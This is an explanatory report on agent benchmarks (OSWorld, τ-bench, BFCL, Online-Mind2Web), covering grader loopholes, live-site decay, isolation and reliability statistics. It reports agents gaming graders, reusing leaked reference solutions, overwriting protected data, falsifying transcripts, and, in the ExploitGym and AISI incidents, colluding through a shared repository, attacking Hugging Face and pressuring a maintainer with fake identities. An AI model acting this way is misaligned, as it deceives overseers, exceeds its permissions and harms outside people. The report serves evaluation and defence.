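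Some shortcuts leave out part of what the user needed. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the user wants an animated slide made the way a tutorial video demonstrates. GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered images instead of the editable objects the tutorial called for. The grader checked for those objects and withheld credit. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

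The hotel-booking task is harder to judge. The user asks the agent to select a suite and leave the personal details to her. A moving pop-up and unresponsive buttons hindered GPT-5.5, so it searched the website's code for internal functions and called them using the browser's login session. It then wrote the checkout page's URL itself, including the dates and the price. The page showed the right hotel and suite, and the agent scored 1.0.

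This did no harm on a test site, but on a real one the agent might have skipped a warning or a cancellation policy, and the page might have shown a price the hotel had not offered. The user would have no reason to suspect either problem.

Forcing a program to close can do damage too. While making a presentation, GPT-5.5 force-closed LibreOffice five times, then discarded the recovery data when the program offered to restore it. The model earned a partial score of 0.75. On a user's computer, the same commands could have destroyed unsaved work in other documents.

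Even a harmless shortcut can make a score misleading. Six OSWorld 2.0 tasks, including the hotel booking, test agents on screens that keep changing. GPT-5.5 passed three of them, but this 50% pass rate is poor evidence that it can keep up with a moving screen. It got through the hotel booking by avoiding the pop-up, and it beat Chrome's dinosaur game with a script that watched the screen and pressed the keys. The benchmark's developers labelled the dinosaur run "untested" for this skill.

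Agents can also reach the right result by breaking the rules of the job, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas call "corrupt success". According to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), they found it in 27% to 78% of the successes credited to tool-using agents. That range is too wide to apply to any particular benchmark.

### Offering tools openly

Benchmarks can make comparisons fairer by giving every agent the same shortcuts. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) added 158 tools to OSWorld in *OSWorld-MCP* and let agents choose between a tool and an ordinary mouse or keyboard action at each step. They judged that the tools could make 250 of the 361 tasks more efficient. For example, installing a VS Code extension takes at least four steps on the screen but one with a tool.

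The table shows average results over three runs with a limit of 50 steps:

| Agent | Score, screen only | Score with tools | Steps, screen only | Steps with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 20.2 | 17.0 |

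Tools roughly doubled the scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but added only about three points to Claude Sonnet 4's. Most likely, o3 and Gemini often chose the right action but couldn't carry it out with a mouse. Agent S2.5, which paired o3 with a second model that located items on the screen, scored 47.1% without tools. That result supports this explanation, although Agent S2.5's planning framework probably also helped.

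Jia and colleagues report a misleadingly named "tool invocation rate", which counts a task only if the agent passed it and also made the right choice about whether to use a tool. The rate can therefore never exceed the overall score. The highest was only 36.3%, for Claude Sonnet 4, and they conclude from this that models don't use tools enough. But Sonnet 4 passed only 43.3% of tasks and made the right choice in about 84% of those passes, so its main problem was failing tasks rather than ignoring tools.

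Showing an agent more tools can lower its score. The harness normally showed agents only the tools relevant to the current application. When it showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, the model's score with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

The tools may also suit OSWorld unusually well, because the researchers made some of them by having o3 write code for OSWorld's own tasks and packaging the 72 solutions that worked. Reviewers then removed tools that were too specific to one task, but the rest could still fit these tasks better than a typical company's tools would fit its work. The models are from 2025, and the best agents of late 2026 depend less on such help. In the office tests by Artificial Analysis, code tools added only about two points to the top scores.

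### Credit for doing nothing

An agent that does nothing can pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, including one in which the right response is to refuse a refund on a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that the same agent would pass only 6% of the retail tasks. It would also look perfectly reliable on the airline tasks, because its pass^k stays at 38% as the number of attempts, k, rises, while a real agent's usually falls.

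Checking the agent's reply for required text doesn't always show that the agent has the intended skill. If the required text is just "4", an agent could pass by sending the customer everything in the database.

The free passes make ordinary scores hard to interpret. Of the 50 airline tasks, an agent can pass 19 by doing nothing, and the other 31 require a change. An agent that scores 70% has passed 35 tasks. If it passed all 19 do-nothing tasks, it made the right change in only 16 of the other 31, or 52%. If it made all 31 changes correctly, it passed only 4 do-nothing tasks and probably tends to give customers things it should refuse. Reporting the two groups separately would distinguish these agents.

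Exploiting the grader is a less crude way to earn credit than doing nothing. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026) built an automated system that looks for ways to satisfy a benchmark's grader without doing the work. They tested it on ten well-known agent benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena but not BFCL or τ-bench. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

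The study shows that a high score can't by itself rule out cheating, so someone has to look at how the agent got it. This doesn't mean that published OSWorld scores are fake, since the researchers set out to defeat the graders, while most agents are trying to do the task.

The same researchers also tried to repair the benchmarks. Their first fixes stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but the system soon found new ones on most benchmarks. Repairs worked best where the design already kept the agent well separated from the grader. After three rounds, the system could no longer find a way to cheat on OSWorld or WebArena, but several other benchmarks would need a redesign.

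### Answers within reach

OSWorld's tasks and reference files are public, and its virtual machines have internet access, so an agent could in principle download a task's finished spreadsheet and submit it. Epoch AI knew of no case in which an agent had done this.

Agents have also used improper methods to pass tasks on coding benchmarks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. It counted a pass as a violation if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used an improper method that affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. The most common violation was finding the reference solution in a software project's version history.

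On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix real software, the results varied enormously. The table shows the share of passed tasks with at least one violation:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

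The sharp fall in the newest models' rates may reflect better behaviour, but the test conditions also differed. Some runs may have had less access to the project's history or the internet, and Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment. The rates also depend on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

An honest agent can score lower on such a test. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had committed a violation in 12 of those 13. From the scores alone, a reader might conclude that the newer model was less capable.

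These agents used access that the test had left open, whereas a few others have broken out of their test environments altogether.

An agent can also get an undeserved pass without searching for the answer. In an MCP Atlas task, an agent opened a web page that returned only its introduction. The agent still passed after claiming that a particular artwork was number 17 on the page's list, adding a gallery number and saying it had verified everything. Luo and colleagues treated this as a weakness in the grader because there was no evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited it.

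### Small models tuned for function calling

Exposure can also happen during training. Training a model on the same functions and style of request as BFCL's may be enough to give it an advantage, even if the developer doesn't copy the benchmark's questions.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GenesisFunc*, took 1,000 tools from BFCL's evaluation set, used language models to write new conversations around them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those conversations. They call BFCL "in-domain" for this model, but a leaderboard entry would not show this.

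Their comparison of other models shows how well small, specialised models can do on BFCL's single-turn tests:

| Model | Type | Curated items | Live items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 91.2% | 76.9% |
| ToolACE-8B | Tuned for function calling | 91.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| xLAM-8B | Tuned for function calling | 84.6% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 84.0% | 60.0% |
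| GPT-4o | General | 83.9% | 70.5% |

ToolACE-8B beat GPT-4o by seven points on curated items and ten on live ones. The 7-billion-parameter model in *FunReason* (2025) also beat a larger one, scoring 83.7% on single-turn items to Llama 3.3 70B's 73.9%. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) reports that synthetic training data raised various base models' multi-turn scores by 6 to 25 points, enough to outscore DeepSeek and a Gemini model.

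Tuning is only part of the explanation. Qwen3-8B, the general model that Xu and colleagues started from, already scored 88.6% on curated items, above both GPT-4o and the specialised xLAM-8B. Small models can handle single calls well. A cheap specialised model may be the right choice for a company that needs only such calls.

The gains may not carry over to tools the model hasn't been trained on. *TTPA* (2025) warns that BFCL may favour models whose training data resembles BFCL's. *ToLeaP* (2025) reports that ToolLLaMA, which was trained on more than 16,000 functions from the RapidAPI marketplace, did well on a related benchmark but failed on BFCL requests that used functions from the same marketplace. This is only a case study, and a difference in format could explain the failure.

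Some of the gains do seem to transfer. Xu and colleagues report that their model beat open models of similar size on API-Bank and ACEBench, two benchmarks whose tools it hadn't trained on.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* measures transfer more directly. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B to use simulated office tools, then tested it on progressively less familiar work. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the share of the original model's failures that training removed:

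| Test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools and kinds of task | 53% | 99% | 98% |
| New kinds of task, with distractor tools | 52% | 81% | 60% |
| An online shop with unseen tools | 74% | 83% | 35% |
| BFCL average, best training recipe | 68.7% | 70.0% | 4% |

The BFCL row comes from a different mix of training data and a different scoring method, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The benefit still shrank steadily as the tests became less like the training data. The model had learned something general about calling functions, but much less than its 99% on the office tools suggested.

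Some of what the model learned was tied to particular tool names. It learned to ask for confirmation before deleting an event or sending an email, but often failed to ask with unfamiliar tools that were just as risky. The developers of the small Hammer models had earlier noticed that their models relied too much on function names, so they hid the names during some of the training.

A model can also do well on familiar tests after training has made it much worse at other tasks. In one of Kovalenko and Redchych's experiments, public training data taught the model to refuse requests it should have handled. Its results on the office tasks still looked perfect, but its score on BFCL's curated items fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. Filtering out the refusals brought the score back to 84.8%. BFCL was useful here because the researchers hadn't built their training data around it.

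### Defences and their costs

Keeping tasks private makes it harder for agents to look up answers and for developers to train on them, but it also makes mistakes in the tasks harder to find. Outsiders found many of OSWorld's faults because its files were public. A benchmark could publish some tasks for inspection and keep a similar set private, but somebody would have to write both sets and replace the private one if it leaked. Privacy also doesn't prevent agents from using scripts or bypasses, or from passing some tasks by doing nothing.

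A null-agent baseline takes much less work. Before releasing a benchmark, developers can run one agent that does nothing, another that always refuses and a third that returns all the data it can find. They should report these agents' scores beside the real ones. This would have exposed the 38% that a null agent earns on τ-bench, as well as the 8.1% that OSWorld gives an agent for declaring every task impossible. It won't catch an agent that does real work without using the intended skill.

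Developers can look for subtler loopholes by trying to cheat on their own tasks, as the OSWorld 2.0 team did with human reviewers and coding agents. In the team's example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a driving route would pass if the grader checked only the stops along the way. The team still expects agents to discover quirks of its simulated websites over time.

Reviewing trajectories can reveal what an agent did, but it takes far more work than running a script. In the study by Luo and colleagues, one model judged each passing run, a second challenged the verdict, and a third settled disagreements. To check the method, two of the researchers independently reviewed 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was deserved in 34 of them, but one was consistently stricter, and their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25.

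Closing a loophole can change the task. Three models had completed a robot-modelling task by downloading an existing description of the robot. After Luo and colleagues cut off internet access, each model got three new attempts, and only one attempt, by Claude Fable 5, succeeded. The task was much harder than its earlier pass rate had implied. Cutting off internet access also can't work for tasks that need live websites.

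A repair also needs testing with new runs. In one coding task, the researchers blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected material, and replaying the agent's commands no longer reached it. But another copy of the material remained elsewhere on the machine, and one of seven new attempts found it.

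## Testing agents in live software

Blocking internet access closes many loopholes, but it also removes the websites where agents do much of their work, so benchmark designers have to decide how much of the real internet to allow.

### Live sites, copies and frozen machines

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can book a hotel room. The agent could use a real booking site, a copy that the tester runs, or a virtual machine that holds saved pages and has no internet connection. Each choice gives something up:

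| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live website | High, with real prices, pop-ups and bot checks | Poor, because the site can change between runs | The agent can make real bookings and contact real people |
| Self-hosted copy | Good, but only for the features the tester rebuilt | Good, because the tester can reset the data | Bookings and messages stay on the tester's machines |
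| Frozen machine | Limited to the stored files and pages | Best | Best, as long as the machine really is offline |

Saved pages work especially badly for testing agents on websites. According to *An Illusion of Progress*, the saved version of a dynamic site is always incomplete, so an agent can't explore and has to follow the route someone recorded. Self-hosted copies allow exploration, but fully replicating a modern site takes so much work that benchmarks include only a few sites.

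Many benchmarks mix these approaches. OSWorld's virtual machines start from a frozen state but have internet access, while *OSWORLD 2.0* combines self-hosted sites with the open web. Each self-hosted site keeps separate data for each browser session, so several agents can use the same site at once without seeing one another's changes.

A copy also lets testers watch an agent do something harmful. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a healthcare project and upload the code to the benchmark's own GitLab server. The testers had planted a secret access key in one of the project's files. The model read the file, uploaded it with the rest and earned the full score of 1.0. A separate safety check then found the key. If the key had been real and the site public, strangers could have copied it.

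But a copy can contain things that no real site would. When GPT-5.5 bypassed the hotel site's visible buttons, some of the internal functions it called had the benchmark's task number in their names. A real booking site's internal functions would not be built for the test, and the site might have blocked the agent for probing them.

### How live tests decay

Of the tenth of OSWorld tasks that rely on live data, Epoch AI describes one as particularly brittle. It asks for the cheapest hotel in New York City for two adults next weekend. To grade it, a script looks for particular elements on the TripAdvisor page that the agent has reached. It finds them by absolute XPath, an address that counts every layer of the page from the top. A made-up example might look like this:

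```
/html/body/div[2]/main/div[4]/div[1]/button
```

If TripAdvisor adds a banner above the hotel list, `div[4]` becomes `div[5]` and the script finds the wrong element or nothing. From then on, every agent fails the task, even if it finds the cheapest hotel.

Tasks with fixed dates also expire. A request for a flight on 12 May becomes impossible to fulfil on 13 May. Using "next weekend" instead avoids this problem, but the right answer then changes from week to week, so the grader has to look it up or check only that the agent reached the right kind of page. AssistantBench, a test of research on the open web, includes only questions whose answers don't change. This makes grading easier but excludes questions about current prices and tasks such as filling in a form.

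Some sites try to block bots, and Dong and colleagues found in their audit that bot checks were among the causes of the broken AssistantBench tasks. They also say tasks can go stale when login details expire.

A site may also show different prices, languages or cookie notices depending on where the visitor seems to be. The OSWorld 2.0 team ran its machines in one of Amazon's US data centres and sent all web traffic through a residential proxy, which makes it appear to come from a home connection. Another team running the same tasks from an office in Berlin might see different pages.

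These faults can make a newer agent look worse than an older one. If a quarter of OSWorld's live-data tasks broke over a year, an agent that used to pass them would lose about 2.5 points without getting worse. Testers can check for this by rerunning an older agent in the same week as the new one. If the older agent's score has fallen since its first test, the websites have probably changed.

### Online-Mind2Web

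By early 2025, the developers of some web agents were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress* tested whether the tasks were too easy by building a simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened one result and looked for the answer there. The agent completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

WebVoyager's lenient model judge probably raised the scores too, because it relied on the agents' final answers, which sometimes included invented details. With GPT-4o as the judge, its verdicts matched human verdicts on only 71.3% of the attempts by Browser Use, one of the agents that scored near 90%.

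The researchers then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark, and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated recorded solution. They kept 167 tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. The simple search agent completed only 22% of a sample of these tasks. It completed about half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

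Each agent started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt from the agent's actions and screenshots. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. SeeAct, which dated from early 2024, was the best of those four at 30.7%, and Browser Use scored 30.0%.

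Browser Use's 60-point drop shows that a score near 90% on 15 sites was a poor guide to how the agent would do on the wider web. The drop doesn't measure how much the agent's developers overstated its ability, because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, graders and rules on searching.

Even the best agents struggled with details. Of Operator's errors, 57.7% involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, but the six agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard.

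*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on many benchmarks, reported a best score of 42.3% in October 2025, for SeeAct with GPT-5. Operator had scored higher six months earlier, but the leaderboard tested only SeeAct and Browser Use, with 12 language models. SeeAct's score had risen about 12 points since the original study. The leaderboard predates all the leading models of late 2026. Those models do far better than their predecessors on other computer-use tests, so the leaderboard's scores are of little use for judging them.

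Online-Mind2Web also leaves out sites with strong bot protection, a weakness that is hard to avoid, so its scores apply only to sites that agents can access. The researchers promised to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. That keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years may come from different tasks as well as different versions of the websites.

### Clicking on an old screenshot

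An agent's speed affects its score when the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. On OSWorld 2.0's hotel site, for example, a pop-up drifts around the screen. In one run, it was in the upper right when the agent aimed at its close button, in the lower left in the next screenshot, and in the middle right in the one after.

Suppose a button moves sideways at speed $v$ and the agent's click lands $d$ seconds after the screenshot. A click aimed at the centre of the button will hit only if the button has moved less than half its width $w$:

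$$
v d < \frac{w}{2}
$$

If a 30-pixel button moves at 50 pixels per second, an agent that aims at its centre has 0.3 seconds to click before the button moves away from that point. A model that takes five seconds would miss the centre by 250 pixels, and one that takes two seconds would miss it by 100.

*OSWORLD 2.0* points out that extra reasoning can't make up for this delay if the agent aims each click from a single screenshot. But an agent that can run code can write a script to act for it. GPT-5.5's script for the dinosaur game, for example, could react much faster than the model. Success on a moving screen therefore depends partly on whether the harness allows scripts.

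Timing matters on ordinary pages too. The OSWorld 2.0 harness waits three seconds after each action so that the screen can update. On a slow computer, the agent may still see a half-loaded page. A longer pause would slow the test further, and at Claude Opus 4.7's average of 318 steps per task, the pauses already take about 16 minutes. Agents also choose to wait, and waiting made up 13.9% of the actions in the benchmark's behaviour study.

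Sending several commands at once saves time, but the later commands act on a screen the model hasn't seen. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged nearly five tool calls per step and completed slightly more tasks than with single commands, so sending a few commands at once seems safe when the screen mostly stays still.

A real website may time out before a slow agent finishes. Operator took up to 44 minutes on the harder Online-Mind2Web tasks, long enough for many sites to log a user out or release a room they were holding. Testers who run their own virtual machines could pause them while the model computes its next action, so its speed wouldn't affect the score. That would suit a study of how well agents make decisions, but a customer would care about the score without pauses.

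### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the agent has to break into test software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain its actions. Within days, about 700 of the agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

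OpenAI invited METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the isolation failed. The agents had separate sandboxes but installed software from the same internal package repository, which didn't keep its users apart. Some agents noticed signs of the others there and began leaving messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the repository as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

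ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some tasks that no agent could solve as intended, and the agents given these tasks were usually the first to look for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the grader to also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check.

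The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. Some worked on tampering with the test software, the grader or their own transcripts, and one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

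METR also found that agents had falsified, on a small scale, parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsified parts showed a different command from the one the agent had run.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though those agents were often unreliable. Their data missed a small fraction of the activity, and they couldn't explain why many of the agents had stopped early on 12 July. The inquiry didn't cover a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

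### The UK test with an open connection

On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in its tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. It had been testing seven models on security challenges in simulated computer networks. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

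In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the investigation found no real-world harm, but that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. But AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

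AISI concluded that its own test design had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people. When it published the report, AISI still couldn't say how far the agents had understood that their targets were real.

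If each run used one model, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. But these numbers don't give a reliable rate of misconduct, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A tester can reset a virtual machine between runs, but can't reset someone else's website to remove the accounts and messages an agent left there.

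### What isolation has to cover

The OpenAI agents needed isolation from one another as well as from the outside world. Any service they share can become a way to communicate, even one that only supplies software. Giving each agent its own read-only copy of the packages would remove that channel and make most tasks only slightly less realistic, but it would require more storage and set-up work.

Testers also need to confirm that a machine meant to be offline has no internet access. In a separate review of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One evaluation partner had built all four tests. Automatically trying to reach an outside address before each run could catch such mistakes.

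### What agents should be allowed to do

Many tasks require an agent to read the web, but far fewer require it to create accounts or post messages there. A network filter can allow only the sites on a list. Dong and colleagues recommend such lists for self-hosted tests to stop agents from looking up the answers, and the lists would also limit the harm an agent could do. AISI is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks and will now require a reason for granting internet access.

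These limits can make a test less informative. A human attacker can use the whole internet, so an agent tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. An office agent tested only on approved sites never has to decide whether an unfamiliar page is trustworthy. Testers can recreate some of these situations with fake sites and simulated people, as OSWorld 2.0 does, but they can include only problems they anticipate.

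Evaluators need to deal with broken tasks before the run begins. An impossible task distorts the score in an ordinary benchmark, but in both of these incidents it also seems to have made agents more likely to break the rules. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Giving agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible, as OSWorld does, might also make them less likely to cheat.

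### Logs that agents can't change

If an agent can substitute other commands for the ones it appears to run, the tester needs records from outside the sandbox as well as a transcript. These records, such as network traffic and changes to shared services, must be stored where the agent can't alter them. An independent record of every command would have made the OpenAI transcripts easier to trust.

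Good logs also let testers search for problems they missed. After its incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic used a simple scan for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as the original four.

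AISI is introducing monitors that can block actions during a run, because a search afterwards can't stop an agent from messaging a stranger. A cautious monitor will sometimes stop an agent that has found an unusual but legitimate solution, so testers should report stopped runs separately instead of counting them all as failures.

Testers still need live sites to answer some questions, such as whether an agent can get through a real login or handle a recent redesign. They could run these tests with dedicated accounts, the site owner's permission and a person who approves every payment or message. Such a test would be small and slow, and its score would depend on both the agent and its supervisor.

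## What changes a score: repeated runs, harness and budget

A published score depends partly on luck and partly on how the developers ran the test. An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even with the same model, harness and grader. Developers can also raise an agent's score by allowing more steps, adding tools or giving it several tries.

### Two agents that both score 80%

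Suppose two agents attempt the same set of tasks ten times. Agent A solves the same 80% of tasks every time and fails the rest. Agent B has an independent 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both average 80%, but they differ on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

| | Average score | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
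| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | Nearly 100% | 11% |

Agent B's pass^10 is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. A company that can check each result and retry would prefer B, because B eventually solves every task. If nobody checks the results, A is easier to manage, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

To estimate both measures, a tester runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes, $c$. For one task:

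$$
\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}
\qquad
\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}
$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ attempts. The left numerator counts the choices that contain only failures, and the right numerator counts those that contain only successes. The tester then averages the results over all tasks.

If an agent passes a task in three of five attempts, both attempts succeed in three of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 30%. At least one attempt succeeds in nine of the pairs, so pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed success rate overestimates pass^2 on average, and here it would give 36%.

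### Ten runs on OSWorld

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the Agent S3 framework with GPT-5 on OSWorld. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it solved about 42% in some runs and failed them in others.

Yutori's copy of the leaderboard lists an average of 62.6% over ten runs for Agent S3. If every task were equally difficult, that average would imply a pass^10 below 1%. Agent S3 is somewhere between the two imaginary agents, with many tasks it completes reliably and many it doesn't.

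The researchers then changed one condition at a time to see what made agents unreliable. They ran each task three times per condition. The table shows pass^3:

| Condition | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
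| Up to five retries, with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The cosmetic changes included a different wallpaper, larger or smaller cursors, new icons and a dock on another side of the screen. The researchers also changed the time zone, which might matter in a task that depends on the date. The drop in Sonnet 4.6's score was statistically significant, but the drop in GPT-5's was not.

Deterministic decoding removes the randomness with which a model normally chooses each token. In tests on three smaller models, it raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three still passed some tasks on only some attempts, so random token choice can't be the only cause of inconsistent results. Small differences in the environment, such as how quickly a window opens, could still lead an agent to act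 differently.

GPT-5 wrote the clarified instructions by reading the grading code and adding any requirements the user hadn't mentioned. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand, because 20 had made the task impossible and 5 had revealed too much. Clarification raised GPT-5's average success rate by 10.5 points and its pass^3 by 12.2, so most of its gain came from solving more tasks, not from solving the same ones more consistently. Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 rose by 6.1 points, twice as much as its average success rate, so it did become more consistent.

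Some of the clarifications worked around faulty graders. One user asked for five addresses, but the grader accepted only three, so the rewritten instruction asked for three. Another user asked the agent to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Sonnet 4.6 did so, but the grader checked the inactivity timeout instead, so the feedback named that setting and the value the grader required. A real user couldn't give that kind of help, so the gains from feedback are probably larger than an ordinary conversation would produce.

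Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute unreliability to chance during execution, ambiguous instructions and agents choosing different plans on different attempts. To test the last cause, they had a model compare successful and failed attempts and write a plan for the next ones. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 on the clarified tasks rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Sonnet 4.6's fell to 63.2% and then recovered to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Sonnet, which often used code, made changes that the planning model couldn't see.

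### Are newer models more consistent?

The best evidence on newer models comes from other benchmarks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on 26 τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a test of web research and file work. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

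Their consistency measure scores each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that passed. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Agent A would score 1 overall and Agent B 0.36. An agent that fails every task would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues also rephrased the instructions and made tools fail at random. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many were sensitive to the rephrasing.

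Some late-2026 models are still inconsistent across repeated runs. On 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) of 54.2% and a pass^3 (success in all three) of 31.2%. On a different group of tasks, where the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were identical.

An agent's average score can stay the same between runs even when many individual task results change. On a 278-task subset of *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both of its screenshot-only runs, but 17.3% of the tasks (about 48) had a different result the second time. For Gemini 3 Flash, working through a browser-automation framework, the result changed on 2.5% of tasks.

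### How large a gap could be chance?

If a benchmark's tasks are a random sample of similar work, the 95% margin of error for a pass rate $p$ on $n$ tasks is roughly:

$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

The 95% margin of error is about ±4 percentage points for a score of 80% on OSWorld's 361 tasks, and about ±8 points for a score of 20% on OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks. That 20% score is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 28%.

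Repeated runs reduce only part of this uncertainty. Agent A would get exactly 80% every time on the same tasks, but it might score higher or lower on a different set. Ten runs of Agent S3 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so two single runs could easily differ by two or three points even on the same tasks.

Comparing two agents task by task is more precise than comparing their totals. Suppose an agent's old version passes 289 of OSWorld's 361 tasks and its new version passes 303, a gain of 3.9 points. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a margin of error of ±5.6 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

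Now suppose the new version passes 22 tasks that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one passed. The other 331 tasks had the same result both times and say nothing about which version is better. Looking only at the 30 disagreements reduces the margin to ±2.9 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives:

$$
\frac{(22-8)^2}{22+8}\approx 6.5
$$

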